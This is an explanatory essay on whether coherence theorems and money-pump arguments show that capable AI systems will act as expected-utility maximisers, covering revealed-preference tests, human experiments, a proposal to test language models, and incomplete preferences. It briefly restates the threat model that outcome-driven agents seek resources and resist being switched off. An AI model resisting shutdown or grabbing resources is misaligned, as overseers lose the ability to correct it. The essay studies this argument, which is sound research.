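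Grace also argues that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can fit a utility function to it, since the preferences and beliefs inside it may conflict. She describes two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. From outside, the cars behave the same way, but we expect the second to drive off eventually.

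Her main example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the classes. The program might have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change by its own standards. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and programs that don't waste money may displace it.

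Grace thinks reform is much more likely to make such a program more goal-directed than to make it want the exact sequence of trades it made. If a creature is indifferent to trading for a red ball at any rate from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting one particular sequence of trades, or something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. The reformed creature wants roughly what it wanted before and wastes less in getting it, so it pushes the world more forcefully in that direction.

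This is a plausible hypothesis about agents that already want things, and Shah's construction doesn't refute it. But Grace has to assume that the agent notices its conflicts, cares about them and can change itself, or that someone else does this for it. She admits she doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years. She also isn't sure that a truly incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards. And she grants that the argument may not apply to something that has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, in which case the twitching robot would be under no pressure to become coherent.

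Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned the idea of inner preferences. Grace defines a preference by behaviour, as something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. Ngo thinks this leaves her open to Shah's objection, because we have to infer the preferences from what the agent does. If so, the definition also builds in some goal-directedness, since a thing that favours certain outcomes across many circumstances is already steering towards them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary published two weeks after Grace's essay, includes this as a condition. It says to expect some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards more goal-directedness, "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness".

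### What training removes

Shah's essay was partly a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, and Yudkowsky recently commented under it that the objection misses how the argument works. His version starts with the fruit trader, who here pays a penny for each of her three swaps. He then argues that if we train an AI system by reinforcement learning, and reward or penalise it according to later outcomes, training will penalise strategies that go in circles. He says evolution has done the same to animals, so most of them behave in daily life as though their desires were ranked.

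Suppose a developer trains a trading program and scores each run by the money left at the end. A program that goes around the circle of trades a hundred times loses $3 and gets a lower score. Following Shah, one could say that the program might very strongly prefer histories that contain circular trades, in which case it has lost nothing according to its own preferences. Yudkowsky replies that training would remove this preference along with the trades, since the score depends only on the money left.

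This is a strong argument, and it explains why nobody expects a trained system to behave like the twitching robot, but it doesn't rest on the axioms. Another commenter answered Yudkowsky by splitting the case for danger into two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason still to be given. The second is that an agent that cares about outcomes and is highly competent will seek resources and resist being switched off. Shah argues that the case needs both parts and that the axioms don't establish the first. An agent that wants only to act at random, without planning ahead, could do so with perfect competence and never gather any resources.

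Training can supply the first part. The commenter agrees that developers already train AI systems on outcomes, especially when they reward a model for answers that a computer can check. But how much circling the training removes depends on what developers grade. If swaps were free, the circling program would finish with as much money as any other, so a score based on money would not penalize it. Developers could also grade each action by whether a supervisor approves of it, as some researchers have tried. A program trained that way might keep circling if the supervisor approved.

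Even when the grades depend only on outcomes, the program may not come to care about those outcomes. Turner has warned against treating a reward as the goal of the system that receives it. Rewards change the program in training, and the result could be a desire for money or a large set of habits that happened to make money. A program with the desire and one with the habits might behave alike in familiar markets and differently in new ones, much as the robots did when we swapped the wires.

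The commenters also argued about a pretend stock market for high-school students who don't care about winning and only want the prices to show numbers they find funny, such as 67. These students would miss many easy profits. A critic replied that they would soon run out of play money, and the students who trade sensibly would then set the prices. That is probably true, but it happens because students who trade badly lose money in this game, and they may still want the price to be 67 after they have none left.

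Part of this dispute is over what "coherence argument" means. Some people use the term for the whole case, including the claim about training. Others, including the commenter who split the case in two, use it only for the claim that agents that are good at steering towards outcomes will act like utility maximisers.

### What each side concedes

Most of Shah's critics accept his central claim. A colleague who reviewed the essay on 8 December 2019 wrote that its main point was true and that the first section proved it. A more critical reviewer agreed that the theorem doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, but thought Yudkowsky had meant that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected-utility maximisation is the right way to model it. Fernandez and Grace both say the logical point is correct. Yudkowsky still thinks the objection fails, but he bases his reply on how training works and doesn't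 claim that the theorem is enough.

Shah never argued that AI systems will be harmless. In his own review, five days after his colleague's, he said that people are likely to build goal-directed agents and that the case for this rests on intuitions about what people will build. He later came to think it more likely that reinforcement learning with large neural networks will lead to powerful AI, and therefore more likely that powerful AI will be goal-directed. At Grace's suggestion, he also changed "imply" to "entail" in the title "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior", because in ordinary speech "imply" can mean "make more likely".

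The commenter who split the argument in two shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism and thinks we should strongly expect powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. He still thinks the missing premise is important because, while no theorem proves it, someone may find a way to build a capable system that also cares about other things.

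## Investors on budget lines: what makes expected utility testable

We can fit a utility function to a twitching robot because we can choose the outcomes after watching it. Economists who study shoppers and investors instead decide in advance that the outcomes are amounts of goods or money. They record prices and budgets, so they know what else the person could have bought, and they usually assume that people prefer more to less. Under these restrictions, two purchases can refute the claim that someone maximises utility.

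### Two purchases that no utility function fits

An investor has tokens to spend on two assets, and unspent tokens are worthless. At prices (2, 1), a unit of asset 1 costs 2 tokens and a unit of asset 2 costs 1. At these prices she buys (4, 0), four units of asset 1 and none of asset 2. Later, at prices (1, 2), she buys (0, 4).

Each purchase cost her 8 tokens, when the other bundle would have cost only 4. The first time, she could have bought (0, 4) and spent the remaining 4 tokens on more of both assets. So if she bought the best bundle she could afford, she prefers (4, 0) to (0, 4). By the same reasoning, the second purchase implies that she prefers (0, 4) to (4, 0). No utility function fits both purchases if more is better. Without that assumption, we can fit both by giving every bundle the same utility, as we could with the robot's histories.

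With more purchases, the contradiction may run through a longer chain. An investor reveals a preference for one bundle over another if she buys the first when the second would have cost no more, and the preference is strict if the second would have cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y, she never reveals a strict preference for y over x. This rules out a circle like the fruit trader's, but made of purchases instead of swaps.

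In 1967 the economist Sidney Afriat proved that GARP is all we need to check. As Echenique (2019) states the theorem in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, the following are equivalent for any finite record of purchases:

1. Some utility function makes every purchase the best affordable one, and under that function every bundle has a better one close by.
2. The record satisfies GARP.
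3. We can give each purchase k a utility V(k) and a positive number λ(k) such that, for any two purchases j and k, V(j) ≤ V(k) + λ(k) × (what bundle j would have cost at the prices of purchase k, minus what bundle k cost).
4. Some increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase the best affordable one.

In the third statement, λ(k) is roughly the utility of one more token. For our investor, the statement requires V(2) ≤ V(1) − 4λ(1) and V(1) ≤ V(2) − 4λ(2). Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −4(λ(1) + λ(2)), which is impossible because λ(1) and λ(2) are positive.

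If she had bought (1, 6) and (6, 1) instead, each would have cost 8 tokens when the other bundle cost 13, so V = 0 and λ = 1 would work for both purchases. The proof in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) turns such numbers into a utility function by taking the minimum of several increasing functions, one for each purchase. Here, apart from a constant, it gives the smaller of 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂, which is one of many utility functions that fit the purchases.

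The fourth statement implies that no finite record of this kind can prove that someone dislikes blends of equally good bundles. Any record that fits some utility function in which more is better also fits a concave one, and under a concave utility function, a blend of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either of them.

Afriat's theorem also yields predictions. Suppose we have seen only the first purchase, (4, 0) at prices (2, 1), and the investor now has 8 tokens to spend at prices (1, 2). She could buy (4, 0) again for half her tokens, so she must prefer whatever she buys now to (4, 0), which means she could not have afforded it before. She must therefore buy more than 2⅔ units of asset 1 and fewer than 2⅔ of asset 2, which leaves two thirds of her new budget line. This modest prediction can fail, as it did when she bought (0, 4). It assumes that she prefers more to less and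 that her tastes stay the same.

### Measuring inconsistency

GARP either holds or fails, and someone who slips once in fifty purchases fails it. In 1972 Afriat proposed a measure, now called the critical cost efficiency index, of how badly someone fails. To compute it, we work out what else the investor could have afforded if she had only a fraction e of the tokens she spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear.

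Our investor's index is 0.5. If e is above 0.5, her pretend budget is more than 4 tokens, so she still reveals a strict preference for each bundle over the other. At 0.5, the bundle she didn't choose would have cost exactly her pretend budget each time, so neither preference is strict. One interpretation of the index is that she wasted up to half her tokens.

### What the chances add

So far the assets could have been any two goods. Now suppose each unit of asset 1 pays $1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and each unit of asset 2 pays $1 in state 2 and nothing in state 1. A bundle is then an act in Savage's sense, and the bundle (1, 3) pays $1 in state 1 and $3 in state 2.

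At prices (1, 2), an investor buys (1, 3) for 7 tokens. A single purchase can't violate GARP, so some utility function over bundles fits it. But suppose she knows that the two states are equally likely. Then (3, 1) offers the same chances of $1 and $3 for 5 tokens. With the other 2 tokens, she could have bought one more unit of asset 2 and held (3, 2), which has an expected utility of ½u(3) + ½u(2). The bundle she bought has an expected utility of ½u(1) + ½u(3), which is lower for any u that increases with money.

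This single purchase refutes expected utility and every other theory on which the investor wants more money and cares only about the amounts and their chances, including rank-dependent utility. The refutation depends on the states being equally likely and on her knowing that they are.

If the probabilities are her own, the purchase fits expected utility again, because she may think state 2 is more likely. If her utility is logarithmic, she divides her tokens in proportion to her probabilities, so spending 6 of her 7 tokens on asset 2 would mean her probability for state 2 is 6/7. If her utility is the amount of money, a probability of 2/3 for state 2 makes (1, 3) as good as any other point on the budget line.

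If the investor is risk-averse, meaning that an extra dollar is never worth more to her when she has more money, she must assign state 2 a probability of at least 2/3. One more token would buy her $1 in state 1 or 50 cents in state 2. Since she already has more money in state 2, she would have spent so much on that state only if she thought it at least twice as likely as state 1.

She then buys (6, 4) at prices (3, 4), spending 34 tokens. GARP still holds, since (6, 4) would have cost 14 tokens at the earlier prices and she spent only 7. This purchase gives her more money in state 1 than in state 2, and asset 1 costs three quarters as much as asset 2. A risk-averse investor would choose it only if she thought state 1 at least three quarters as likely as state 2, which puts her probability for state 2 at 4/7 or less. The first purchase required that probability to be at least 2/3, so no single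 probability fits both purchases.

### Echenique and Saito's condition

In 2015 Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the general condition that rules out such contradictions. We pick pairs of payoffs from the record, each with a larger and a smaller payoff. Every state must appear as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones, and so must every purchase. For each pair, we divide the price of the larger payoff by the price of the smaller one. The product of these ratios must not exceed 1 for any pairs that meet these requirements.

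For our investor, pairing $3 with $1 from the first purchase gives a ratio of 2/1, and pairing $6 with $4 from the second gives 3/4. The product is 1.5, so she violates the condition.

The condition works because a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser spends her budget so that each price is proportional to the probability of the state times the utility of an extra dollar there, with a constant that depends only on the purchase. When we multiply the price ratios, the balancing cancels the probabilities and the constants. This leaves the utility of an extra dollar at each larger payoff divided by its utility at the smaller one, and risk aversion means none of these ratios can be above 1. So once we allow for any beliefs she might hold, she must still buy more in states where money is cheaper.

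Echenique and Saito also proved the converse. If a record meets the condition, some positive probabilities and some increasing, concave utility function fit it. Savage's theorem requires preferences between all acts, including ones that nobody could perform, whereas this one requires only a list of purchases. However, it doesn't guarantee a unique probability, as Savage's does. For example, the first purchase alone was consistent with a probability of either 2/3 or 6/7.

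It also assumes risk aversion, and our investor's two purchases conflict only under that assumption. Suppose someone badly wants at least $3, would like to reach $4, and cares very little about other differences. If her probability for state 2 is 0.55, she could make both purchases and maximise expected utility each time. With 7 tokens she can secure $3 in only one state, so she picks the likelier one. With 34 tokens she can secure $4 in both states, and she spends the rest on the asset that pays slightly more per token.

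*Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2020) gives a test that can allow for people who like risk. As Echenique explains, we need to consider only the payoffs that occur somewhere in the record, plus zero. If we can assign higher utilities to larger payoffs so that each purchase is at least as good as every affordable bundle made up of these payoffs, then some utility function over all amounts of money fits the record. This reduces infinitely many comparisons to a finite number. The test is fast to compute when the probabilities are known, but much harder when they are the buyer's own beliefs.

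### What people buy

In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (2007), Choi, Fisman and colleagues had 93 students and staff at Berkeley choose points on budget lines. Each person faced 50 lines with different slopes and lengths, knew the chances of the two states, and received the payoff from one randomly chosen round. For comparison, they also simulated 25,000 choosers who picked points at random. The simulated choosers averaged 0.60 on the efficiency index, and none scored above 0.95. The participants averaged 0.954, and 60 of the 93 scored above 0.95.

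A high score from a short test is weak evidence of consistency. With only 10 budget lines instead of 50, a fifth of the random choosers satisfied GARP perfectly, and half scored above 0.90.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013), Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran the experiment online with 1,182 Dutch adults, who each chose from 25 budget lines, with both assets equally likely to pay. The average score on the index was 0.881. But someone who puts every token into asset 1 scores a perfect 1, even though she often buys the more expensive of two assets that are equally likely to pay. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every purchase to the data, with the two assets and their prices swapped. Anyone who cares only about amounts of money and their probabilities should be equally happy with the mirror image. For the purchase of (1, 3) at prices (1, 2), the mirror image is (3,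 1) at prices (2, 1). Each purchase costs 7 tokens at prices where the other would have cost 5, so a buyer with a perfect score drops to 5/7, or about 0.71. With the mirror images included, the Dutch average fell to 0.733.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) reported that a score one standard deviation higher on the index goes with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. The index therefore seems to measure something that matters outside the experiment, although people who choose carefully may also save more for other reasons.

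Few people come close to expected utility. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, analysed the Dutch data and two similar American surveys. Of the 3,724 people, five made choices that exactly fitted risk-averse expected utility with the stated 50–50 odds.

An exact test is strict, so Echenique and colleagues also measured how far people were from passing. They point out that the efficiency index is the wrong tool for this because it shrinks budgets without changing relative prices, while expected utility concerns how purchases respond to relative prices. Their measure is how much we would have to distort the prices or the probabilities to make someone's choices fit expected utility. In one of the American surveys, with 1,119 people, the median person would have had to treat the even chances as odds of about 3.5 to 1 on at least one budget line.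 That is a large distortion, but the measure depends on a person's worst purchase, so one careless click can raise it.

In the same survey, the median efficiency index was 0.889 for fitting any utility function and 0.730 for fitting expected utility. The second figure comes from Polisson and colleagues' method, which lets people like risk, so assuming risk aversion isn't the main problem. The Dutch average fell by about as much when Choi and colleagues added the mirror images, a step that doesn't assume expected utility. So a good part of the failure probably comes from people who buy too much of the more expensive asset, rather than from something subtler like a violation of independence.

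Some of the failures do look like violations of expected utility in particular. One of the Berkeley subjects bought nearly equal amounts of both assets when their prices were similar, and put everything into the cheaper one when the prices were far apart. The first habit fits someone strongly averse to risk and the second someone who doesn't mind it, and no single utility function for money accounts for both.

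These subjects knew the chances, but those in Echenique, Imai and Saito's *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) did not. They saw the past price of a simulated stock and were offered assets that paid if the price later rose, fell or stayed about the same. Each person faced 20 budget lines.

| Sample | Mean efficiency index | Satisfied GARP | Fitted risk-averse expected utility with their own probabilities |
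|---|---|---|---|
| 127 students in California | above 0.98 | a majority | none |
| 501 American adults | 0.970 | 44.3% | 1.8% |

The students did a little better when the assets depended on chips drawn from a bag, but fewer than one in ten passed even then. People did respond to prices in the right direction, but not regularly enough to pass. In the stock task, 92% of the students tended to buy less of an asset when it was more expensive. When the test allowed people to have several probabilities in mind and judge each bundle by the worst of them, only one more of the 501 adults passed.

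Inattention explains some of this. Two consecutive questions had the same prices and budget, but asset 1 paid out in one more state in the second. Nobody should buy less of asset 1 the second time, yet about 40% of the adults did, and 22% cut their purchase by more than five of their 100 tokens. But at least three quarters of the adults passed this check to within five tokens, and hardly any of them made choices that fitted expected utility. No one in Dembo and colleagues' experiment did either.

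### Andrews's proposal for AI systems

In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes giving such tests to AI systems by generating large numbers of choice problems, collecting a model's answers, and computing how far they are from satisfying the axioms. Developers could report the result as a score or use it as a penalty in training. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the test only compares the model's answers with one another. Long series of questions exhaust human subjects but are easy to give to a language model.

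Andrews covers three kinds of consistency. The first requires stated probabilities to obey the laws of probability, because otherwise a set of bets can exploit them for a sure profit. The second uses Afriat's theorem, and the third uses Echenique and Saito's. Researchers have given language models budget problems of Afriat's kind, but Andrews found no test of whether the models meet Echenique and Saito's condition.

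Andrews adapts the efficiency index to that condition. We multiply the larger payoff in each pair by a fraction e and keep the pair only if that payoff is still larger. The score is the largest e at which no violation remains. Our investor scores 2/3, because two thirds of $6 is not more than $4, and dropping that pair removes the contradiction. Unlike the measure based on distorted prices, this score changes smoothly with the payoffs, which makes it more useful as a training penalty.

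The theorems are attractive mainly because they work in both directions. If a model's answers satisfy GARP, no further test of those same answers can show that they don't maximise some utility function. The guarantee covers only the answers the developer collected. Whether the model stays consistent on new problems or under different wording has to be tested, so Andrews recommends describing each problem in several ways. Andrews would also test consistency only within a fixed role, such as a forecaster or a shopper, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

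Andrews stresses that consistency doesn't restrict which objective a system pursues. A purchasing program that always spends a patient's entire budget on whisky instead of medicine scores a perfect 1 on the efficiency index. A trading program that is almost certain of something absurd can meet Echenique and Saito's condition. Penalizing inconsistency during training could make either program more reliable at what it already does. Andrews therefore wants to use these tests alongside other ways of evaluating and training models.

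### Predicting the next purchase

Suppose a trading program has bought (1, 3) at prices (1, 2), and we want to know what it will do with 34 tokens at prices (3, 4). The answer depends on what we are willing to assume:

| Assumptions | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Some utility function fits | None |
| More is better | It spends all 34 tokens |
| More is better, only money and its chances matter, and the program knows that the states are equally likely | It buys at least as much of asset 1 as of asset 2 |
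| Risk-averse expected utility, more is better, and the program's own probabilities stay the same | It buys at least as much of asset 2 as of asset 1 |

The last two predictions are opposite, although an expected-utility maximiser could satisfy either set of assumptions. The prediction in the third row depends on the known chances. Given those chances, it follows from the prices, without our having seen the program buy anything. The purchase of (1, 3) has already refuted the assumptions behind this prediction.

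In the fourth row, we can infer from the earlier purchase that the program gives state 2 a probability of at least 2/3, but only because we assume risk aversion. Without that assumption, the program might buy (6, 4), like the investor who badly wanted $3. The prediction also assumes that nothing changed between the two purchases. If the program reads overnight that the two states are equally likely and revises its probabilities to match, we can no longer use the first purchase to predict the second.

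## A trader with incomplete preferences

Each of those predictions assumes that some utility function fits the trading program's purchases. Many people expect this of any capable program because they think a program whose choices fit no utility function will lose things it values.

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, gave an early version of this argument. His company was trying to build self-improving AI systems. He thought it would be hard to show that a system with a complicated history obeys a given list of axioms, and easier to show that breaking them is harmful. He therefore replaced the axioms with "vulnerabilities", which use up an agent's resources without any benefit by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste time and fuel driving in circles. Omohundro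 claimed as a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximiser, and he expected self-improving systems to remove any vulnerabilities they found.

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of Alice, who has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, three apples fewer than if she had never traded, which is a dominated result if she likes apples. One reader noted that every trade would be an improvement for someone who dislikes both fruits and minds an orange 3.5 times as much as an apple. Yudkowsky believes that a large family of "coherence theorems" links losses like Alice's to departures from expected utility.

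Set out in steps, this coherence argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to accept dominated results.
2. Sufficiently capable agents won't accept dominated results.
3. So sufficiently capable agents can be represented as maximising expected utility.

### The theorems don't mention losses

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't support the first premise. Both are about which preferences can be represented numerically, and neither involves trades or losses. Allais's choices, for example, fit no utility function but don't lead to a dominated result. Thornley checked the other results cited as coherence theorems and found none that establishes the premise. Even Wald's theorem assumes complete preferences.

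Arbital's *Coherence theorems* is more cautious, and suggests only that we might be able to prove something of this kind. Some smaller results do involve losses. One of Thornley's critics proved that if an agent names a price for every possible swap, and no series of swaps can drain its money, then its preferences don't go in circles. But an agent that can price every swap already has complete preferences. Completeness is an important condition to leave out when describing a theorem, since an agent without it can't be an expected-utility maximiser, though critics are right that any short description leaves out some conditions.

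### Pennies from a fruit trader

Some arguments for the axioms do involve losses, and these are called money pumps. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) dates the first one to 1955, in a story about a professor who keeps bribing his department head for a different post. Our fruit trader, who prefers bananas to apples, cherries to bananas and apples to cherries, loses money in the same way if she pays a penny for each swap, because three swaps bring her back to the fruit she started with.

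She can avoid this if she knows which swaps are coming and thinks ahead. She would pay to swap a cherry for an apple at the end, so if she accepts the cherry, she will end up with an apple. She prefers a banana to an apple, so she pays one penny to swap her apple for a banana and stops there.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe a pump that works even on people who think ahead. Suppose our trader has an apple and knows that she will get up to three offers:

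| Offer | If she accepts, trading ends and she has | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | her apple, less a penny | she gets offer 2 |
| 2 | a cherry | she gets offer 3 |
| 3 | a banana | she keeps her apple |

She would accept the banana at offer 3, because she prefers bananas to apples. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between a cherry and a banana, and she would take the cherry. Offer 1 is then a choice between her apple less a penny and a cherry, and she pays the penny because she prefers apples to cherries by more than that. Yet she could have refused all three offers and kept the apple without paying.

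This is a good argument against preferences that go in circles, but transitivity requires more than the absence of circles. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in her coffee and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent within the first two pairs but not the third. Her strict preferences don't form a circle, but they violate transitivity when combined with her indifference. Gustafsson (2022) gives a separate money pump for such cases in *Money-Pump Arguments*, which assumes that her preferences are complete.

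### The egg and the album

In Thornley's example, an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. But she still has no preference after the dollar is added, so she has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one of the options. An agent with even one preferential gap violates completeness.

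Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg less a dollar, and B the album. The trader prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between A and B or between A-minus and B. No utility function fits these preferences. As *Why Not Subagents?* explains with pizzas, a utility function would have to assign equal utilities to options she has no preference between. A and A-minus would then both have the same utility as B, so she couldn't prefer A to A-minus.

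Gaps in preferences can come from competing goals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a person with several utility functions that disagree. Our trader might have one for money, which favours the egg, and one for sentiment, which favours the album. If she adds them up with fixed weights, the gaps disappear. She might instead rule out an option only if another is better by both functions, and choose among the rest some other way, perhaps at random.

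Now suppose she starts with the egg. Someone offers her the album for it, and she accepts because she has no preference against the swap. He then offers her the egg back for the album and a dollar. She has no preference against this either, so she might accept. She would then have the egg and one dollar less (A-minus), when she could have kept A.

This trader's preferences allow her to pay but, unlike the fruit trader's, don't require it. She could keep the egg, or keep the album once she has it, without going against any of her preferences. The pump works reliably only on someone who accepts every trade she has no preference against.

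### Thornley's rule

Thornley proposes that agents with gaps in their preferences never choose an option that they consider strictly worse than one they have already turned down. When the trader swaps the egg (A) for the album (B), she turns down A. A-minus is strictly worse than A, so under this rule she keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer A-minus to B.

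Could the rule ever make her act against a preference? Thornley argues that it couldn't, on three assumptions:

- her strict preferences are transitive;
- she knows in advance which trades she will be offered;
- she can use backward induction, which means predicting her later choices and taking them into account in her earlier ones.

Suppose she turns down A and later has to choose between C and D. The rule causes trouble only if she prefers C to D but the rule forbids C because it is worse than A. But then D is also worse than A, by transitivity. Since she knew about that choice and could think ahead, she would have kept A instead of giving it up for a choice between two worse options. The same reasoning works for longer series of trades.

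If the trader doesn't know what is coming or can't think ahead, she may still lose something. Thornley would blame this on her ignorance or poor reasoning, not on her preferences.

One critic offered to fill in the trader's missing preferences himself, by swapping her things in whichever direction completes the pump, since she has no grounds to object. But if she has no preference between the album and A-minus, she has no grounds to accept the swap either, and the rule gives her a reason to refuse it.

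### Does the rule complete her preferences?

Another objection is that an agent who follows the rule ends up acting as if her preferences were complete. Once the trader has given up the egg, she always chooses the album over A-minus, just as she would if she preferred it. Each time she turns down an option, the rule settles more of the choices that her preferences left open.

This is partly true, but the rule doesn't make her behave like someone with a complete ranking. Suppose she has A-minus and refuses to trade it for the album. Someone then gives her back her dollar, so that she has A, and offers her the album again. This time she accepts. The rule allows both choices, because the album isn't strictly worse than anything she has turned down. If her preferences were complete, her refusal would mean that she ranks A-minus at least as high as the album, and her later acceptance would mean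 that she ranks the album at least as high as A. She would then have to rank A-minus at least as high as A, which she doesn't. So no complete ranking fits her choices, even though she has lost nothing.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a more general rule, under which the agent compares whole plans instead of single trades. The rule is meant to ensure that no one can use the agent's preferences to force it into a sure loss, and that the agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Someone who refused every swap she didn't strictly prefer couldn't be forced into a sure loss, but she might pass up a sure gain. If our trader knew that she could swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, refusing the first swap would cost her the dollar.

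A reader objected that such an agent commits to a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies that the important question is whether repeated choice shrinks the set of options the agent may permissibly choose. It argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows what its options will be, or is merely uncertain about them.

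### Offers that nobody announced

Real traders seldom get a list of future offers. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* also considers agents that are unaware of some of their future options, and argues that their set of permissible options can shrink, but only to a limited extent.

For simple swaps, a trader who can always refuse and keep what she has can follow Thornley's rule without foresight, using only her memory, and never act against a preference. Suppose she has followed the rule so far, so nothing she has turned down is better than what she now holds. If the next offer is better than what she holds, she accepts it. Nothing she turned down earlier can be better than the new item, because by transitivity it would also have been better than the old one. If the next offer isn't better, she can refuse it, and she still hasn't turned down anything better than what she holds.

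She may still miss out by keeping the egg if someone would have given her a house for the album. But an expected-utility maximiser who didn't know about the house could have made the same mistake.

The rule can fail if she might lose what she holds. Suppose she swaps the egg for the album, the album burns, and someone then offers her A-minus or nothing. Both are worse than the egg she gave up, so the rule forbids both. She should still take A-minus, so the rule needs an exception. An expected-utility maximiser who had preferred the album would be no better off, so her preferential gap isn't the cause of her bad outcome.

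Complete preferences do have one advantage here, which is that the agent doesn't need to remember its past trades. If it ranks everything, and trades only for things it ranks at least as high as what it has, it can never go from A to B to A-minus. The trader with incomplete preferences has to remember what she turned down to avoid that sequence.

### Gustafsson's four offers

Gustafsson's book is the most thorough defence of money pumps. He agrees that the simple pump for completeness doesn't force anyone to lose, so he constructs one that does, given some further principles. The trader has the egg and knows that she will get up to four offers:

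| Offer | If she accepts, trading ends and she has | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the egg, less $1 | she gets offer 2 |
| 2 | the egg, less $2 | she gets offer 3 |
| 3 | the album | she gets offer 4 |
| 4 | the album, less $1 | she keeps the egg |

She has a gap between every version of the egg and every version of the album, so she might choose either way at offer 4. If she refuses the album at offer 3, she risks ending up with the album less a dollar and can't end up with anything she prefers to the album, so she would accept it as a precaution. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again she might choose either way. If she refuses offer 1, she risks ending up with the egg less $2 and can't end up with anything she prefers to the egg less $1. So she pays the dollar at offer 1, although she could have kept the egg for nothing by refusing all four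 offers.

The argument relies on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Thornley's rule violates it. If the trader follows the rule, she won't accept the album less a dollar after turning down the album, and she won't pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, so she can safely refuse every offer and keep the egg.

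Gustafsson replies that an option the trader has already given up is a sunk cost. By the time she chooses between the album and A-minus, A is gone, and he thinks she should consider only her preference between the remaining options. Ignoring sunk costs is usually good advice, because people who dwell on them often make choices that are worse for them now. But the principle seems least convincing in the case where Gustafsson needs it, because the trader has no preference between the remaining options and so loses nothing by basing her choice on what she gave up.

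Even if this pump succeeds, one axiom, continuity, still has no pump. Gustafsson's argument for it falls just short of a money pump, and Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, concludes that this is enough to leave the first premise unsupported. Someone who won't risk her life for money at any odds violates continuity. She would pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of death, and also to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance. That may be excessive, but the penny lowers her risk of death, so paying it isn't a guaranteed loss.

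### Hammond's decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond published a derivation of expected utility in 1988 that doesn't involve anyone losing money. He starts from a rule that marks at least one option as acceptable at every choice point of every finite decision tree. A summary in Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, which Hammond approved, lists three main premises:

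- **Consequentialism:** if two trees make the same results available, the rule leads to the same acceptable results in both.
- **Consistency:** the rule treats the rest of a tree as it would if the tree had started there.
- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule covers every finite tree that one can build from the results.

Behaviour meets these premises if and only if it fits preferences that are complete, transitive and independent, and that satisfy a weaker form of the sure-thing principle. If it also meets a continuity premise, it maximises expected utility when the probabilities are known.

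Our trader cannot satisfy all of these premises. Suppose she does, and that she first chooses between A-minus and going on, and then, if she goes on, between the egg and the album. She would never stop at A-minus when she could have the egg, and by consistency both the egg and the album are acceptable at the second step. By consequentialism, the album must then be acceptable in any tree with the same three results. One such tree is the original pump, where she can get the album only by giving up the egg and then choosing between the album and A-minus. By consistency, both are acceptable at that point, so A-minus is an acceptable result, which contradicts our ruling it out in the first tree.

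Hammond's consistency premise, like Gustafsson's separability, requires that past options never affect a choice, and Thornley's rule violates both. Hammond's argument for completeness is powerful for anyone who accepts that requirement, but someone who accepts Thornley's rule can reject the premise without losing anything.

The derivation also establishes completeness only in a limited sense. If the rule marks two options as acceptable, Hammond's theorem counts them as equally good. An agent might instead be unable to compare them and pick one arbitrarily, but its behaviour wouldn't show this as long as its other choices looked like indifference. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out when small changes to the options, like the extra dollar with the egg, do reveal a gap in the agent's preferences. They conclude that such cases needn't be a problem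 for rational choice.

### Rational requirements and capable agents

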